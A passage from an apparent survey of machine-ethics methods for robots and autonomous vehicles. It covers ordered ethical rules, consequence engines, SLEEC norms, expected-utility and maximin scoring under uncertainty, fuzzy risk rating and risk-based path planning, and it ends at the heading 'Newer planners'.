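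Strict priority seems the better choice for a small robot near a dangerous hole, since few people would trade a person's safety for the robot's. It works less well when safety conflicts with privacy, because neither should always take precedence.

### An order over people and robots

Dennis and Fisher had already used ordered principles in ETHAN, the agent for unmanned aircraft. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, which they wrote with colleagues, describes an early prototype. The designers assume that the aircraft's tested procedures are ethical in normal flight. In an emergency, a planning program proposes new plans and labels each one with the principles it would violate, such as avoiding people, avoiding other aircraft or obeying the Rules of the Air. A policy for that kind of emergency ranks the principles, and the agent selects the plan with the least serious violations.

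In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) used model checking to show that the ETHAN agent violates a principle only when every other plan is worse. ETHAN can rank its principles differently in different emergencies, which a fixed ranking of people over robots does not allow. But ETHAN relies on the planner's labels, and the proof does not show whether a plan labelled as harmless would hit someone.

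The 2015 version of the consequence engine gets its outcomes from a simulation instead. It selects an action in four steps:

1. The simulator lists what would happen to people and robots under each action, for example that a person collides with something or that the robot falls into the hole.
2. A table gives each outcome a severity.
3. The engine adds up the severities for people under each action and keeps only the actions with the lowest total. Among those, it does the same for robots.
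4. From whatever remains, the robot takes the action that brings it closest to its goal.

This fixes a flaw in the original rule, which could let the robot drive into the hole when a person was standing safely to one side. With the original ratings, bumping into the person scores 4 for her and every other action scores 0, so the engine discards the bump. It then compares the remaining actions by the danger to the robot and discards driving into the hole.

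The engine still sums the severities for everyone of the same type, so three people in minor collisions (4 each, 12 in total) count for more than one person in the hole (10). Conflicts between people therefore still depend on the designer's numbers, although the order of the rules settles conflicts between people and robots.

To check the engine, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield rebuilt it in a world of 25 squares with the hole in the middle. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each of two people had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The model checker proved that the robot always reached its goal, and that if the robot believes someone is in danger and has a safe path to them, that person never falls. It couldn't prove that nobody ever fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person.

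One of the two people never fell, but the other fell with a probability of 0.71875. The robot couldn't tell that anyone was in danger until they had moved. By then its own first move had taken it to a far corner near its goal, and the hole was in the way. The proof was still correct because it covered only people the robot could reach safely. The three researchers attributed the difference from the e-puck trials mainly to the crudeness of the grid.

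They then checked the ranking without a world. The model checker gave the engine four unnamed actions and tried every combination of four possible outcomes for them: a person in the hole, the robot in the hole, a person in a collision and the robot in a collision. Each action can have 2⁴ = 16 sets of outcomes, so there are 16⁴ = 65,536 combinations for the four actions. In all of them, the engine selected an action that put a person in the hole only if every alternative did so too. It selected one that put the robot in the hole only if every alternative did the same or harmed a person.

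### Five measurements kept apart

Bremner and colleagues implemented ordered reasoning on a real robot. The arena was much the same as in the earlier NAO experiments, and a second NAO again played the person. For each place the robot could go, which they call a task, the simulator produces five measurements: the person's final distance from danger, the robot's distance from its objective, the robot's distance from danger, how far the robot would walk, and how long it would wait for the person on her path.

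The ethical layer compares two tasks first on the person's safety, then on obedience if she has given an order, and then on the robot's safety, as in Asimov's laws. It never adds these scores together. If the tasks are still tied and the person is close to danger, the robot prefers the shorter walk, because it might fall over while walking. If she is far from danger, it prefers the longer wait, because arriving early leaves room for errors in the forecast.

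The layer has a threshold for each of the three main measurements, because a strict order over exact distances would let a millimetre of the person's safety outweigh any risk to the robot. It treats two tasks as equal on a measurement if both meet the threshold. If only one meets it, that one is better. If neither does, the one closer to the threshold is better.

Suppose the person is walking towards danger and has given no order. The robot can intercept her early or late. The thresholds below come from the experiments, but the distances and times are invented.

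| Measurement, highest priority first | Good enough | Intercept early | Intercept late | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's distance from danger | 1.5 m or more | 1.9 m | 1.6 m | Equal |
| Robot's distance from where she ordered it | 0.5 m or less | No order | No order | Skipped |
| Robot's distance from danger | 1.5 m or more | 1.4 m | 1.1 m | Early is better |
| Robot's waiting time | No threshold | 2 s | 12 s | Not needed |

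The extra 30 cm for the person makes no difference, because she is far enough from danger either way. The robot therefore chooses based on its own safety and intercepts her early. A task that let her reach the danger would have ranked lower under the first rule, whatever its other measurements.

If the designer lowers the robot's safety threshold from 1.5 metres to 1 metre, both tasks meet it. The robot then chooses the task with the longer wait and intercepts her late. The designer still makes a trade-off by choosing the thresholds, much as they would by choosing weights, but thresholds are easier to question because each is a distance in metres and concerns one thing.

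### New options and a record of the reasons

Most ethical layers only veto or rank actions proposed by the rest of the system, so they can't carry out a rescue it hasn't proposed. Winfield's e-puck avoided this by testing every point on a grid, which is impractical for a robot that can do many different things. In the version by Bremner and colleagues, the ordinary controller proposes only the two objects in the arena as destinations. If both would leave the person too close to danger, a planner adds three more destinations. The first is the earliest point on the person's path that the robot can reach in time, and the other two are evenly spaced further along.

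This keeps ethics out of the ordinary controller, but the planner's method works only for stopping someone who is walking, and each new kind of danger would need its own method. Bremner and colleagues suggest using machine learning to search for better plans. That kind of search needs an overall score to improve, so the planner would again use a single number, and someone would have to make that number agree with the order of the rules.

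Sometimes the best new action is to ask a question. Dennis and Fisher give the example of a robot in a smoker's home, which might check that the owner knows the risks and, if so, leave them to smoke.

The layer also has an ethical black box, a recorder like an aircraft's, which Winfield and Marina Jirotka had proposed for robots. At each step it stores the positions of both robots, the tasks and their measurements, the robot's beliefs, the rule the robot applied and the result of each comparison. An investigator could read from the log that the robot chose the early interception because both tasks kept the person safe and the early one was safer for the robot. Bremner and colleagues want people outside the manufacturer to have access to these records. They note that some cars already record data, but that companies have let only their own experts see it.

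The team ran five experiments. Four repeated the earlier tests of Asimov's laws, without the rules on walking and waiting, and the robot behaved as the laws require. In one, the person was heading for a dangerous object and had ordered the robot to go there too. The robot stopped her and then went to the object as she had ordered.

In these rescues the robot reached the person from the side, because the simulator had wrongly predicted how long the walk would take. The fifth experiment added the rule on waiting and lowered the danger thresholds from 1.5 metres to 1 metre. The robot then chose a point further along her path and was in front of her when they met, though much closer to the danger. Bremner and colleagues show one trial of each experiment, which they call representative, so the results give little indication of how often a rescue would fail.

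### What the proof covers

The team programmed the decision module in terms of explicit beliefs and rules, a style known as belief-desire-intention programming, and wrote software that translates it from Python for the model checker. The checker supplied every combination of inputs and tested three properties of the task that the module selects:

- No other task is better for the person's safety.
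- If another task comes closer to carrying out her order, it puts her in more danger.
- If another task is safer for the robot, it is worse for her safety or for carrying out her order.

| Tasks to compare | States in the model | Time per property |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| Three, with any inputs | Unknown | Stopped after a week |
| Three, with consistent inputs only | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

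The number of cases grows quickly because the module compares tasks in pairs. Each pair has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible results on the three main measurements. Three tasks make three pairs, with 27³ = 19,683 combinations, and five tasks make ten pairs, with about 206 trillion combinations.

Many of these combinations are impossible. For example, the inputs could make one task safer than a second, the second safer than a third, and the third safer than the first. No task is then the best, so the module selects nothing, and the checker soon found cases in which the robot never acts. The team ruled out such cycles to get the three-task results. This assumption is reasonable for distances in a real room, and the team suggests that a monitor could check it while the robot runs.

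The check covers only three tasks, which was considered enough because the planner adds three. In the rescue experiments, however, the robot had five to choose from. The rules would probably work the same way for five, but the check doesn't establish that.

The proof establishes that the module chooses correctly given its beliefs and the results of the comparisons. If the simulator wrongly predicts that the person will walk to the safe object, the correct choice given that prediction is to leave her alone, and she walks into danger. The proof also does not show that the rules or thresholds are good. A module that put the robot's safety first could pass a similar check against properties written for that order. Bremner and colleagues accept that no proof can show that a robot in an unpredictable world always does the right thing, only that "its actions are taken for the right reasons". *Formal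 Raising* (2026) includes the same qualification when it describes earlier work by Dennis and colleagues, in which verification can show that an agent selects the most ethical plan available "according to a specified policy".

The checker examined a model of the module instead of the Python code itself, so it could also have missed a mistake in the translation. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) avoids this problem by using an agent language called Gwendolen, whose checker examines the program that the robot will actually run. The check is done in advance, so it doesn't slow the robot down.

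### Asking people for the rules

Asimov's laws were only a test case. A group at the University of York looks for rules for real use by asking the people concerned. Townsend and Calinescu helped develop a process for turning broad principles, such as respect for autonomy, into rules for a particular agent. They call these SLEEC rules, for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. Calinescu introduced the framework in November 2026 at the tutorial of FEAR (2026), a workshop in Manchester on formal ethical agents and robots, the day before his keynote there. Scallan (2026), in *Don’t fear, the machine ethicists are here*, reports that the workshop has grown from about five people at its first meeting into a lively community.

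A SLEEC rule gives a response to an event, followed by exceptions that begin with "unless". In *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) developed the language with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists, who preferred this form to ordinary programming constructs. In one example, a firefighting drone must sound an alarm when its camera starts, unless a person is nearby, in which case it must fly home. If the temperature is above 35 °C, neither response is required, because a fire is probably close and matters more than a bystander's privacy.

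The exceptions set priorities for particular circumstances, so privacy can come first in some situations but not others. But the rules don't predict or compare outcomes. They can require a robot to help someone, but they can't determine which of two points on her path is the better place to stop her.

Rules from different people can also clash. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe a home-care robot with these two rules:

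- If the smoke alarm sounds, call the emergency services within two minutes.
- If the user is on the floor, call within four minutes, unless the user does not agree, in which case do not call for four minutes.

Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The robot must call by the third minute and must not call before the fourth. A model checker finds the conflict, and the suggested repair is to shorten the ban on calling to one minute. The robot can then obey both rules, but an exception for fire would have protected the user's refusal for longer.

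Another tool found a worse problem, which was that the robot would not call for help if the user was unconscious, because an unconscious person can't agree to the call. The repair applies the ban only if the user is responsive, so the robot needs a way to check, such as asking "Are you okay?" and waiting for a reply. The tools can also test a robot's design against the rules. In one design, the robot finished fetching ingredients before it dealt with a fall, and the checker produced a sequence of events in which the robot called for help too late. *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti, 2026) applies the same methods to a robot that helps people to dress.

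Other researchers enforce the rules while the robot is working. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) wrote nine main rules for a robot that helps diabetic patients with exercise and diet. If a patient stops exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest. If the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages them instead. If it has already encouraged them, it asks how they are, and if they have a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. When several exceptions apply, the last one listed takes priority.

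In 750 test cases with random conditions, the system always selected the response that the rules required. It took 76.1 milliseconds on average, including 1.68 milliseconds to run the rules. The e-puck's engine had half a second for each cycle, so a formula's greater speed is little advantage at this scale.

The tests show that the software follows the rules, but they don't show whether the rules suit patients. Four academics who had published on SLEEC rules reviewed the rules, and even they disagreed. Two said that a rule against sharing a patient's data without consent protected the patient's autonomy, while another said it merely reflected a legal requirement. De Sanctis and colleagues agreed that it reflected a legal requirement.

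Asking more people would help, but Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue that collecting stakeholders' values can't guarantee a correct system. They want researchers to work out more systematically what properties such a system should have. Calinescu and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows when a set of rules has enough exceptions, or how to settle every conflict between values. They also consider it a good result if their process ends with the project being cancelled because the people concerned can't agree.

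Even an agreed rule can require abruptly different actions on either side of a threshold. With a person nearby, the drone must fly home at 34.9 °C but may keep filming at 35.1 °C. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) expresses SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, where a condition can be partly true, and uses graded test scores to resolve dilemmas. Grades could smooth out such jumps, but someone would again have to choose and defend the numbers.

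## Scoring when outcomes are uncertain

Whether a robot adds up harms or ranks them, it usually compares one predicted outcome for each action, although most real actions can turn out in several ways. A care robot that brings an elderly man hot soup will nearly always deliver it safely, but occasionally he will knock it over and scald himself. To score the delivery, the robot has to combine the likely good outcome with the unlikely bad one.

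### Judging by results or by expectations

Classic utilitarianism judges an act by what actually happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this actual consequentialism and contrasts it with views that judge an act by its foreseeable or likely consequences. Bench-Capon calls the two positions actualism and probabilism.

Reducing Suffering's *Instrumental Judgment and Expectational Consequentialism* gives the example of a doctor choosing between two procedures. One causes 10 minutes of pain for certain, and the other causes 20 minutes with probability 0.1 and otherwise none. He chooses the second because it causes 2 minutes on average, but his patient turns out to be one of the unlucky ones. He chose wrongly if we judge by the result, since the first procedure would have caused half the pain. If we judge by the pain he could expect, he chose correctly and should do the same next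 time.

PhilPapers' *Objective and Subjective Consequentialism* mentions a case by the philosopher Frank Jackson in which a physician must choose between three drugs. The first will relieve the patient's condition without curing it. Of the second and third, one would cure the patient and the other would kill the patient, but the physician can't tell which is which. Most people think she should prescribe the first drug, even though it certainly won't have the best result.

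Like the physician, a robot always has to choose before it knows the result. Actual results are still useful afterwards for checking its probabilities. If a harm that the robot put at 1% happens in 5% of cases, that estimate needs correcting.

### Expected utility and the worst case

The standard way to score an uncertain action is by its expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

As in JEREMY, the agent multiplies the probability of each outcome o of action a by the value of o, and adds the results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends is that one should maximise this sum.

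Suppose the care robot can serve the soup hot or let it cool first. Letting it cool spoils the man's lunch, which scores −2. Serving it hot has a 1% chance of scalding him badly, which scores −100.

| Action | Possible outcomes | Expected utility | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it cool | −2 for certain | −2 | −2 |
| Serve it hot | −100 with probability 0.01, otherwise 0 | −1 | −100 |

A robot serves the soup hot if it maximises expected utility, but lets it cool if it uses maximin, a rule that compares actions only by their worst outcomes.

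The Diversity Reading List's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives two kinds of argument for expected utility. The first concerns the long run. Over 1,000 bowls, letting the soup cool loses 2,000 points, while serving it hot causes about ten scalds and loses about 1,000. Serving it hot would lose more only if it caused more than 20 scalds, and the chance of that is well under 1%. This argument suits robots, because a manufacturer may install the same rule in thousands of them. The second kind relies on representation theorems, which prove that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. One such condition is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

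However, the long-run total does not show that ten people get scalded so that the other 990 can have a hot lunch. The result also depends heavily on the estimated probability. Serving the soup hot is better only if the chance of a scald is below 2%, so if the designer estimates 1% and the true chance is 3%, the robot makes the wrong choice every time.

Maximin doesn't use probabilities, so errors in estimating them don't affect its result. This helps when the probabilities depend on what others decide. Bench-Capon models the fable of the ant and the grasshopper, in which an agent that plays all summer has no food in winter and dies unless a worker shares. He argues that a prudent agent works unless it has reason to think that others will share, or it values pleasure much more than life.

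But maximin also ignores probabilities that are well known. The robot would let the soup cool even if the risk of a scald were one in a billion. Nearly every action also has some terrible possible outcome. If the robot's battery might catch fire while it waits, both actions have a disastrous worst case, and the risk of a scald may no longer determine the choice. The designer then has to exclude outcomes below some probability, which again requires estimating probabilities.

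A designer can combine the two ideas by forbidding any action with more than, say, a 0.5% chance of serious injury, and choosing the remaining action with the highest expected utility. But a limit on single actions doesn't limit the total risk from repeated ones. At 0.5% a day, the man has an 84% chance of at least one scald within a year. Expected utility seems the better default for minor harms that happen often enough to measure. For grave harms, a limit on each person's risk over a longer period seems safer.

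### Rare harm in a simulation

A consequence engine could estimate the chance of a scald by simulating the same delivery many times, varying how the man moves, and counting the scalds. The e-puck's engine simulated each action once per cycle and was limited to 30 simulations per cycle.

Each run has a 1% chance of a scald, so even if the robot spent all 30 independent runs on serving the soup hot, it would see no scald about 74% of the time (0.99³⁰). It would then score hot soup at 0 and serve it. Otherwise it would see at least one scald, estimate the probability at 3.3% or more, score hot soup at −3.3 or worse, and let it cool. The estimates are right on average, but none gives the correct score of −1, and the choice depends on chance. If the true probability were 3%, the robot should let the soup cool, but 40% of the time it would still see no scald and serve the soup hot.

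More runs help, though slowly:

| Independent runs | Chance of never seeing a 1% event |
|---|---|
| 30 | 74% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 300 | 5% |
| 460 | 1% |

At the speed of the e-puck's simulator, 460 ten-second runs would take nearly 8 seconds for one action, and the robot had half a second to simulate all its actions. Estimating the probability of a scald takes more runs than observing it once, about 10,000 for an estimate that is typically within a tenth of the true value. Rarer harms need even more runs, and a harm with a probability of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

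Deliberately simulating dangerous cases gives a much more accurate estimate of risk from the same number of runs. Suppose that scalds happen only when the man reaches out suddenly, that he does so in 2% of deliveries, and that half of those end in a scald. The designer can make him reach out in all 30 runs. About half will then show a scald, and the chance of seeing none is about one in a billion. The robot multiplies the share of runs with scalds by 2% to estimate the real risk, which is 1%. The typical error of this estimate is about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for 30 ordinary runs. Matching that accuracy would take about 3,000 ordinary runs.

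This works only if the designer knows which situations are dangerous and how often they occur. If the man actually reaches out in 6% of deliveries, the estimate will be a third of what it should be, no matter how many runs the robot makes. A robot that skipped the multiplication would score hot soup at −50 and never serve it. Neither method finds a harm that the simulator leaves out, such as an allergy to something in the soup.

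Designers can also make thousands of runs in advance and store the resulting probabilities in the robot. That removes the time limit, but the robot then relies on consequences listed beforehand, and the stored probabilities may be wrong for a man whose hands have started to shake.

### Asking whether the agent would regret its choice

Calculating expected utility requires a value for every outcome on one scale. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects that people often can't assign such values. A holiday in Hawaii is worth more than an apple, but nobody can say how many apples it is worth, and raising an offer from 1,000 apples to 1,001 may not make it more attractive. He also thinks it would be too strict to forbid every action that has any chance of breaking a moral rule.

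Hansson proposed a procedure called hypothetical retrospection, in which one imagines looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, turned it into a program. The program compares each outcome of one action with each outcome of the others, and asks two questions under a given moral theory:

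1. Did the other action turn out better?
2. Could the agent have expected it to be better?

If both answers are yes, the agent would regret its choice. Kolker and colleagues mean that the reasoning behind the choice was faulty. They avoid the word "regret" because people often regret things they could not have known were wrong. The program searches for an action with no regretted outcomes. If every action has some, it chooses the one whose regretted outcomes have the lowest total probability.

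In Hansson's example, someone can have an apple or toss a coin. Heads wins a free holiday in Hawaii, and tails wins nothing.

| Outcome | Did the other action turn out better? | Could one have expected that? | Regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the apple | Yes, compared with heads | Yes | Yes |
| Toss the coin, heads | No | Not needed | No |
| Toss the coin, tails | Yes, the apple beats nothing | No, a half chance of Hawaii beats an apple | No |

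The program therefore tosses the coin. It doesn't need a figure for how many apples the holiday is worth, because the designer puts the two in separate classes and gives the higher class strict priority. Plain expected utility also favors the toss for anyone who values the holiday at more than two apples, so this case doesn't show that the new procedure chooses better.

If all values are on one scale and the only theory is utilitarian, the program always picks the action with the highest expected utility. That action has no regretted outcomes, since no other action has a higher expected utility, and any action with a lower expected utility has at least one. The robot would serve the soup hot, and its choice would still count as justified after a scald. The designer can change this result only by adding a class or another moral theory. If scalds are in a higher class than spoiled lunches,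 the robot lets the soup cool.

But classes reintroduce maximin's fault, because a higher class takes priority however small its probability. Kolker and colleagues acknowledge that the program would choose a tiny chance of the holiday over a lifetime's supply of apples.

They tested the program on an imaginary university library. A student logs on the night before a test, and the system detects that all the other students have borrowed the same book. It can recommend the book, which uses the other students' data without their consent, or not recommend it. If it recommends the book, the student uses it with probability 0.6. The student passes with probability 0.7 with the book and 0.3 without it, and the other students find out with probability 0.05. The expected utilities below follow from these numbers.

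| What the designer counts | Recommend | Ignore | Program's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing +1 | 0.54 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Passing +1, others finding out −1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Passing +1, others finding out −5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | Ignore |
| Others finding out, in a higher class than passing | No single scale | No single scale | Ignore |
| Passing +1, with misuse of data forbidden | 0.54 | 0.30 | Ignore |

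The third choice depends on a difference of 0.01, and setting the value of others finding out to −4 would have reversed it. In the last row, the two theories conflict. Every outcome of recommending the book breaks the rule on data, so recommending it is certain to lead to regret. Ignoring the book leads to regret only if the student fails, which has a probability of 0.7, so the program ignores it.

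The test shows that the program can explain a choice in terms people use, such as "I would do the same again because the other option was riskier". The team did not test whether people find such explanations convincing.

The designer has to supply every outcome, probability, value, class and rule. Probabilities can be given as words, using a scale from intelligence analysis on which "probable" means 75%, give or take 12 points. The scale doesn't help with rare harms, because its lowest word above impossibility means 7%, give or take 5 points. Hansson wanted people to search for outcomes that are both probable and hard to defend, which resembles deliberately sampling dangerous cases. The 2023 program doesn't do this search, so it can't take into account a scald that nobody listed.

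*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to sequences of actions. The designer now describes how each action changes the situation, and the program computes the possible histories. In the main example, Hal is diabetic and has lost his insulin. A delivery will come in two hours, and he has a 0.6 chance of dying in each hour he waits. He could take insulin from his neighbour Carla without permission. If he does, both survive with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla dies with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1.

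If each death scores −10, taking the insulin at once has an expected utility of −1.5 − 1.5 − 2 = −5. Waiting for the delivery scores −8.4, because Hal's chance of surviving both hours is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Waiting an hour and then taking the insulin scores −8.

In a more detailed version, the planner also chose to take the insulin when both lives ranked equally. It still found some regret, probably because Hal might die despite the theft. The planner ran in less than a tenth of a second, but this problem had only 286 combinations of situation and time. The number of histories can grow exponentially with the length of the plan, so the team recommends the method for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. They may try sampling histories at random, which would save time but could miss rare harms, as the 30 simulated deliveries did.

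### Rating risk in fuzzy categories

People often describe a risk as "fairly severe" without being able to put a probability on it. Fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true, lets a program work with such descriptions. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) uses it to rate ethical risk as low, medium or high.

A membership function determines how far a number belongs to each category. *ff4ERA* (2025), a related framework, gives this formula for a triangular one:

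membership = max(0, min((x − a)/(b − a), (c − x)/(c − b)))

Membership rises from 0 at a to 1 at b and falls back to 0 at c. If "medium" severity runs from 2 to 8 on a ten-point scale and peaks at 5, an illness rated 6 is medium to degree (8 − 6)/(8 − 5) = 0.67. It is also high to degree 0.2 if "high" starts at 5 and reaches 1 at 10. A "fairly severe" illness is thus partly in both categories, and the shift from one to the other is gradual.

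Dyoub and Lisi apply this to a care robot whose patient refuses her medicine. The robot rates the severity of her illness and her mental condition, each from 0 to 10, and its rules combine them into a risk of physical harm:

| Severity of illness | Mental condition good | Average | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low risk | Low risk | Low risk |
| Medium | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
| High | Medium risk | High risk | High risk |

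If the risk is low, the robot accepts the patient's refusal. If it is medium, the robot tries again later, and if it is high, it tries again at once. Each rule has a certainty factor between 0 and 1, which reflects how much the experts trust it. The strength of a conclusion is the lowest degree among the rule's conditions, multiplied by this factor. If the illness is severe to degree 0.9, the patient's mental condition is bad to degree 0.8, and the rule's certainty factor is 0.9, the risk is high to degree 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

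The program then combines the conclusions into one figure between 0% and 100%. This figure is a position on a scale that the designers made, not the probability that the patient will come to harm, so the robot can't multiply it by a value to get an expected utility.

Dyoub and Lisi checked the rules by turning them into a Petri net, a diagram in which circles stand for conditions and conclusions and bars stand for the rules connecting them. They followed every path through the net to look for missing rules, contradictions, loops and duplicates, and found none. The check treats each condition as either true or false, so it doesn't cover the blends in which several rules apply at once.

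They then compared the rules with what an expert would expect and found faults. Although the rules had passed the formal check, they left out the long-term consequences of missing the medicine. In two numerical tests, the expert required a strength above 0.70. The example with 0.72 passed, and another case with 0.64 failed.

Because experts don't always agree, *fEDM+* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2026) compares an extended version with three sets of expectations. In one case, the program estimated the risk at 63.1% and recommended trying again immediately.

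| Whose expectations | Try again at once if risk is | Expected here | Agreement required | Agreement found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient advocate | Above 80% | Try later | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| Clinician | 60% or more | Try at once | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Hospital board | Above 70% | Try later | 0.80 | 0.49 |

The recommendation failed all three tests, including the clinician's, even though the clinician wanted the same action. Dyoub and Lisi suggest raising the certainty factors of some rules to bring the scores up. That undermines the factors' meaning, because they are supposed to reflect an expert's trust in a rule, which shouldn't increase just to produce a higher score.

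Their standard is also easy to meet, because a decision is valid if it satisfies at least one of the three. A robot could side with the clinician in one case and with the patient advocate in the next, and pass both times. The comparison is more useful as a record of who disagrees and at what level of risk.

People still have to write the rules, set the category boundaries and choose the certainty factors. *ff4ERA* covers several kinds of risk, such as physical harm and loss of autonomy, so experts also have to weight the risks by comparing them in pairs. When its developers varied all the inputs, the experts' weights and certainty factors influenced the scores most. The same robot could therefore calculate quite different scores for the same patient if a different group of experts supplied these values.

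## Scoring the paths of self-driving vehicles

A self-driving car has better figures to work with than the care robot had for spilled soup. Its software already predicts where other road users will go, and accident records show how serious injuries tend to be at different speeds. The car needs these figures constantly because it keeps choosing new paths, most of which carry at least a small chance of a collision.

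### From a path to a risk

In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) describe a planner that later work still draws on. It repeats this cycle as the car drives:

1. The planner generates many candidate paths from the car's current position and speed.
2. A neural network predicts the most likely path of every other road user, with a spread around it for uncertainty.
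3. For each moment on each candidate path, the planner works out the probability that the car and the other road user will occupy the same space.
4. It estimates how badly each person would be hurt in that collision, from 0 for no injury to 1 for the greatest harm.
5. It multiplies the two numbers to get each person's risk, combines the risks into a cost, and drives the path with the lowest cost for one time step.

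The risk to one person at one moment is therefore

R = p × H

where p is the probability of a collision and H is its severity. This is expected utility with only injuries counted.

Severity depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed. For road user A in a collision with B, the planner estimates that change as

Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. Suppose a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 10 metres per second, or 36 km/h, while she is standing still. Her speed changes by 9.5 metres per second and the car's by only 0.5, so nearly all the harm falls on her.

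A second formula turns the change in speed into a severity:

H = 1 / (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

This gives an S-shaped curve, like that of the NAO robots' safety score. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted its coefficients to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The last coefficient depends on which part of the vehicle is hit.

The curve follows the probability of at least a serious injury, so it does not distinguish a death from a serious injury that heals. Geisslinger and colleagues did not want to decide in general whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. They also left out property damage and personal features such as age and gender.

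The risk along a path changes from moment to moment, and the planner scores the path by its highest risk. Adding up the risks at every moment would count the same possible collision many times. But using only the highest risk gives a car that drives close beside a cyclist for five seconds the same score as one that comes equally close for an instant.

### Lowest total or lowest maximum

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road. The car can brake in its lane, or brake and swerve towards a parked lorry.

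| | Brake in lane | Brake and swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to pedestrian | 0.03 × 0.6 = 0.018 | 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.010 |
| Risk to passenger | 0 | 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.010 |
| Total risk | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Highest risk to one person | 0.018 | 0.010 |

A planner that minimises total risk brakes in its lane. A planner that protects the person at greatest risk swerves, because swerving cuts the pedestrian's risk by nearly half and leaves the passenger at no greater risk than the pedestrian. Both planners use the same forecasts, so better prediction would not resolve the difference between them.

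Better prediction could still change what each planner does. If the probability of hitting the pedestrian in the first path were 3.5% instead of 3%, her risk would be 0.021, and both planners would swerve. The choice based on total risk depends on this difference of half a percentage point, and human movement is hard to forecast that precisely.

In the table, the "worst off" person is the one with the highest risk. Geisslinger and colleagues instead consider the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is. With these numbers, the car also swerves under their rule, because swerving reduces the greatest possible harm from 0.6 to 0.5. But suppose the swerving car would hit the pedestrian at a higher speed, with a probability of 1.25% and a severity of 0.8. Her risk would still be 0.010, yet the planner would brake in its lane to avoid the more severe collision.

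### What the 2022 planner adds up

Geisslinger and colleagues did not choose between these principles. Their planner combines four terms in a weighted sum:

- the average risk to everyone the car has detected;
- the average difference in risk between pairs of people;
- the greatest possible harm, raised to a power to reduce its influence;
- a discount on the risk to people who are responsible for the danger.

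The third term ignores probability, so it can be far larger than the others. In the table, the two paths differ by only 0.001 in average risk but by 0.1 in greatest harm. Raising the harms to the power of 10 shrinks the gap in greatest harm to about 0.005. The choice of power can therefore change which path is selected.

The second term, the difference in risk, has a worse problem, because it can favor a path that is worse for everyone. Suppose a third path puts a risk of 0.020 on both people, which is more than either would face if the vehicle braked in the lane. Its average risk is 0.020 and the difference is zero, for a total of 0.020. Braking in the lane has an average of 0.009 and a difference of 0.018, for a total of 0.027. If the greatest possible harm is the same on both paths, a planner that weights the terms equally ranks the third path above braking. HERA's Pareto principle would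 forbid that choice. With two people, the designer can prevent it by giving the difference less than half the weight of the average.

The responsibility term covers people who break traffic rules, drivers who follow too closely and, to a small extent, anyone in a heavy vehicle. If the planner assigns someone a responsibility of 0.3, it counts only 70% of that person's risk in the average. Geisslinger and colleagues hope this will discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of cars that they know will stop. They concede that the planner can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is fleeing danger.

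The planner first rules out any path above a maximum acceptable risk. It might therefore stay behind a group of cyclists instead of overtaking, however long that takes. Among the remaining paths, it weighs risk against comfort and progress. If every path exceeds the limit, it considers only risk. Geisslinger and colleagues did not set the limit or the weights, which they think society should agree on.

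A test in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios compared the ethical planner, using equal weights, with a selfish planner that considered only the car's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. The ethical and selfish planners both reduced risk for everyone compared with the standard one. The ethical planner put much less risk on pedestrians and cyclists than the selfish one, and only slightly more on the car.

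The accidents that occurred in the simulations support this less clearly. Total harm to people outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The main evidence is therefore that the ethical planner lowered the risk estimated by its own model. The other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so the team left the responsibility term out of the test.

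### Newer planners

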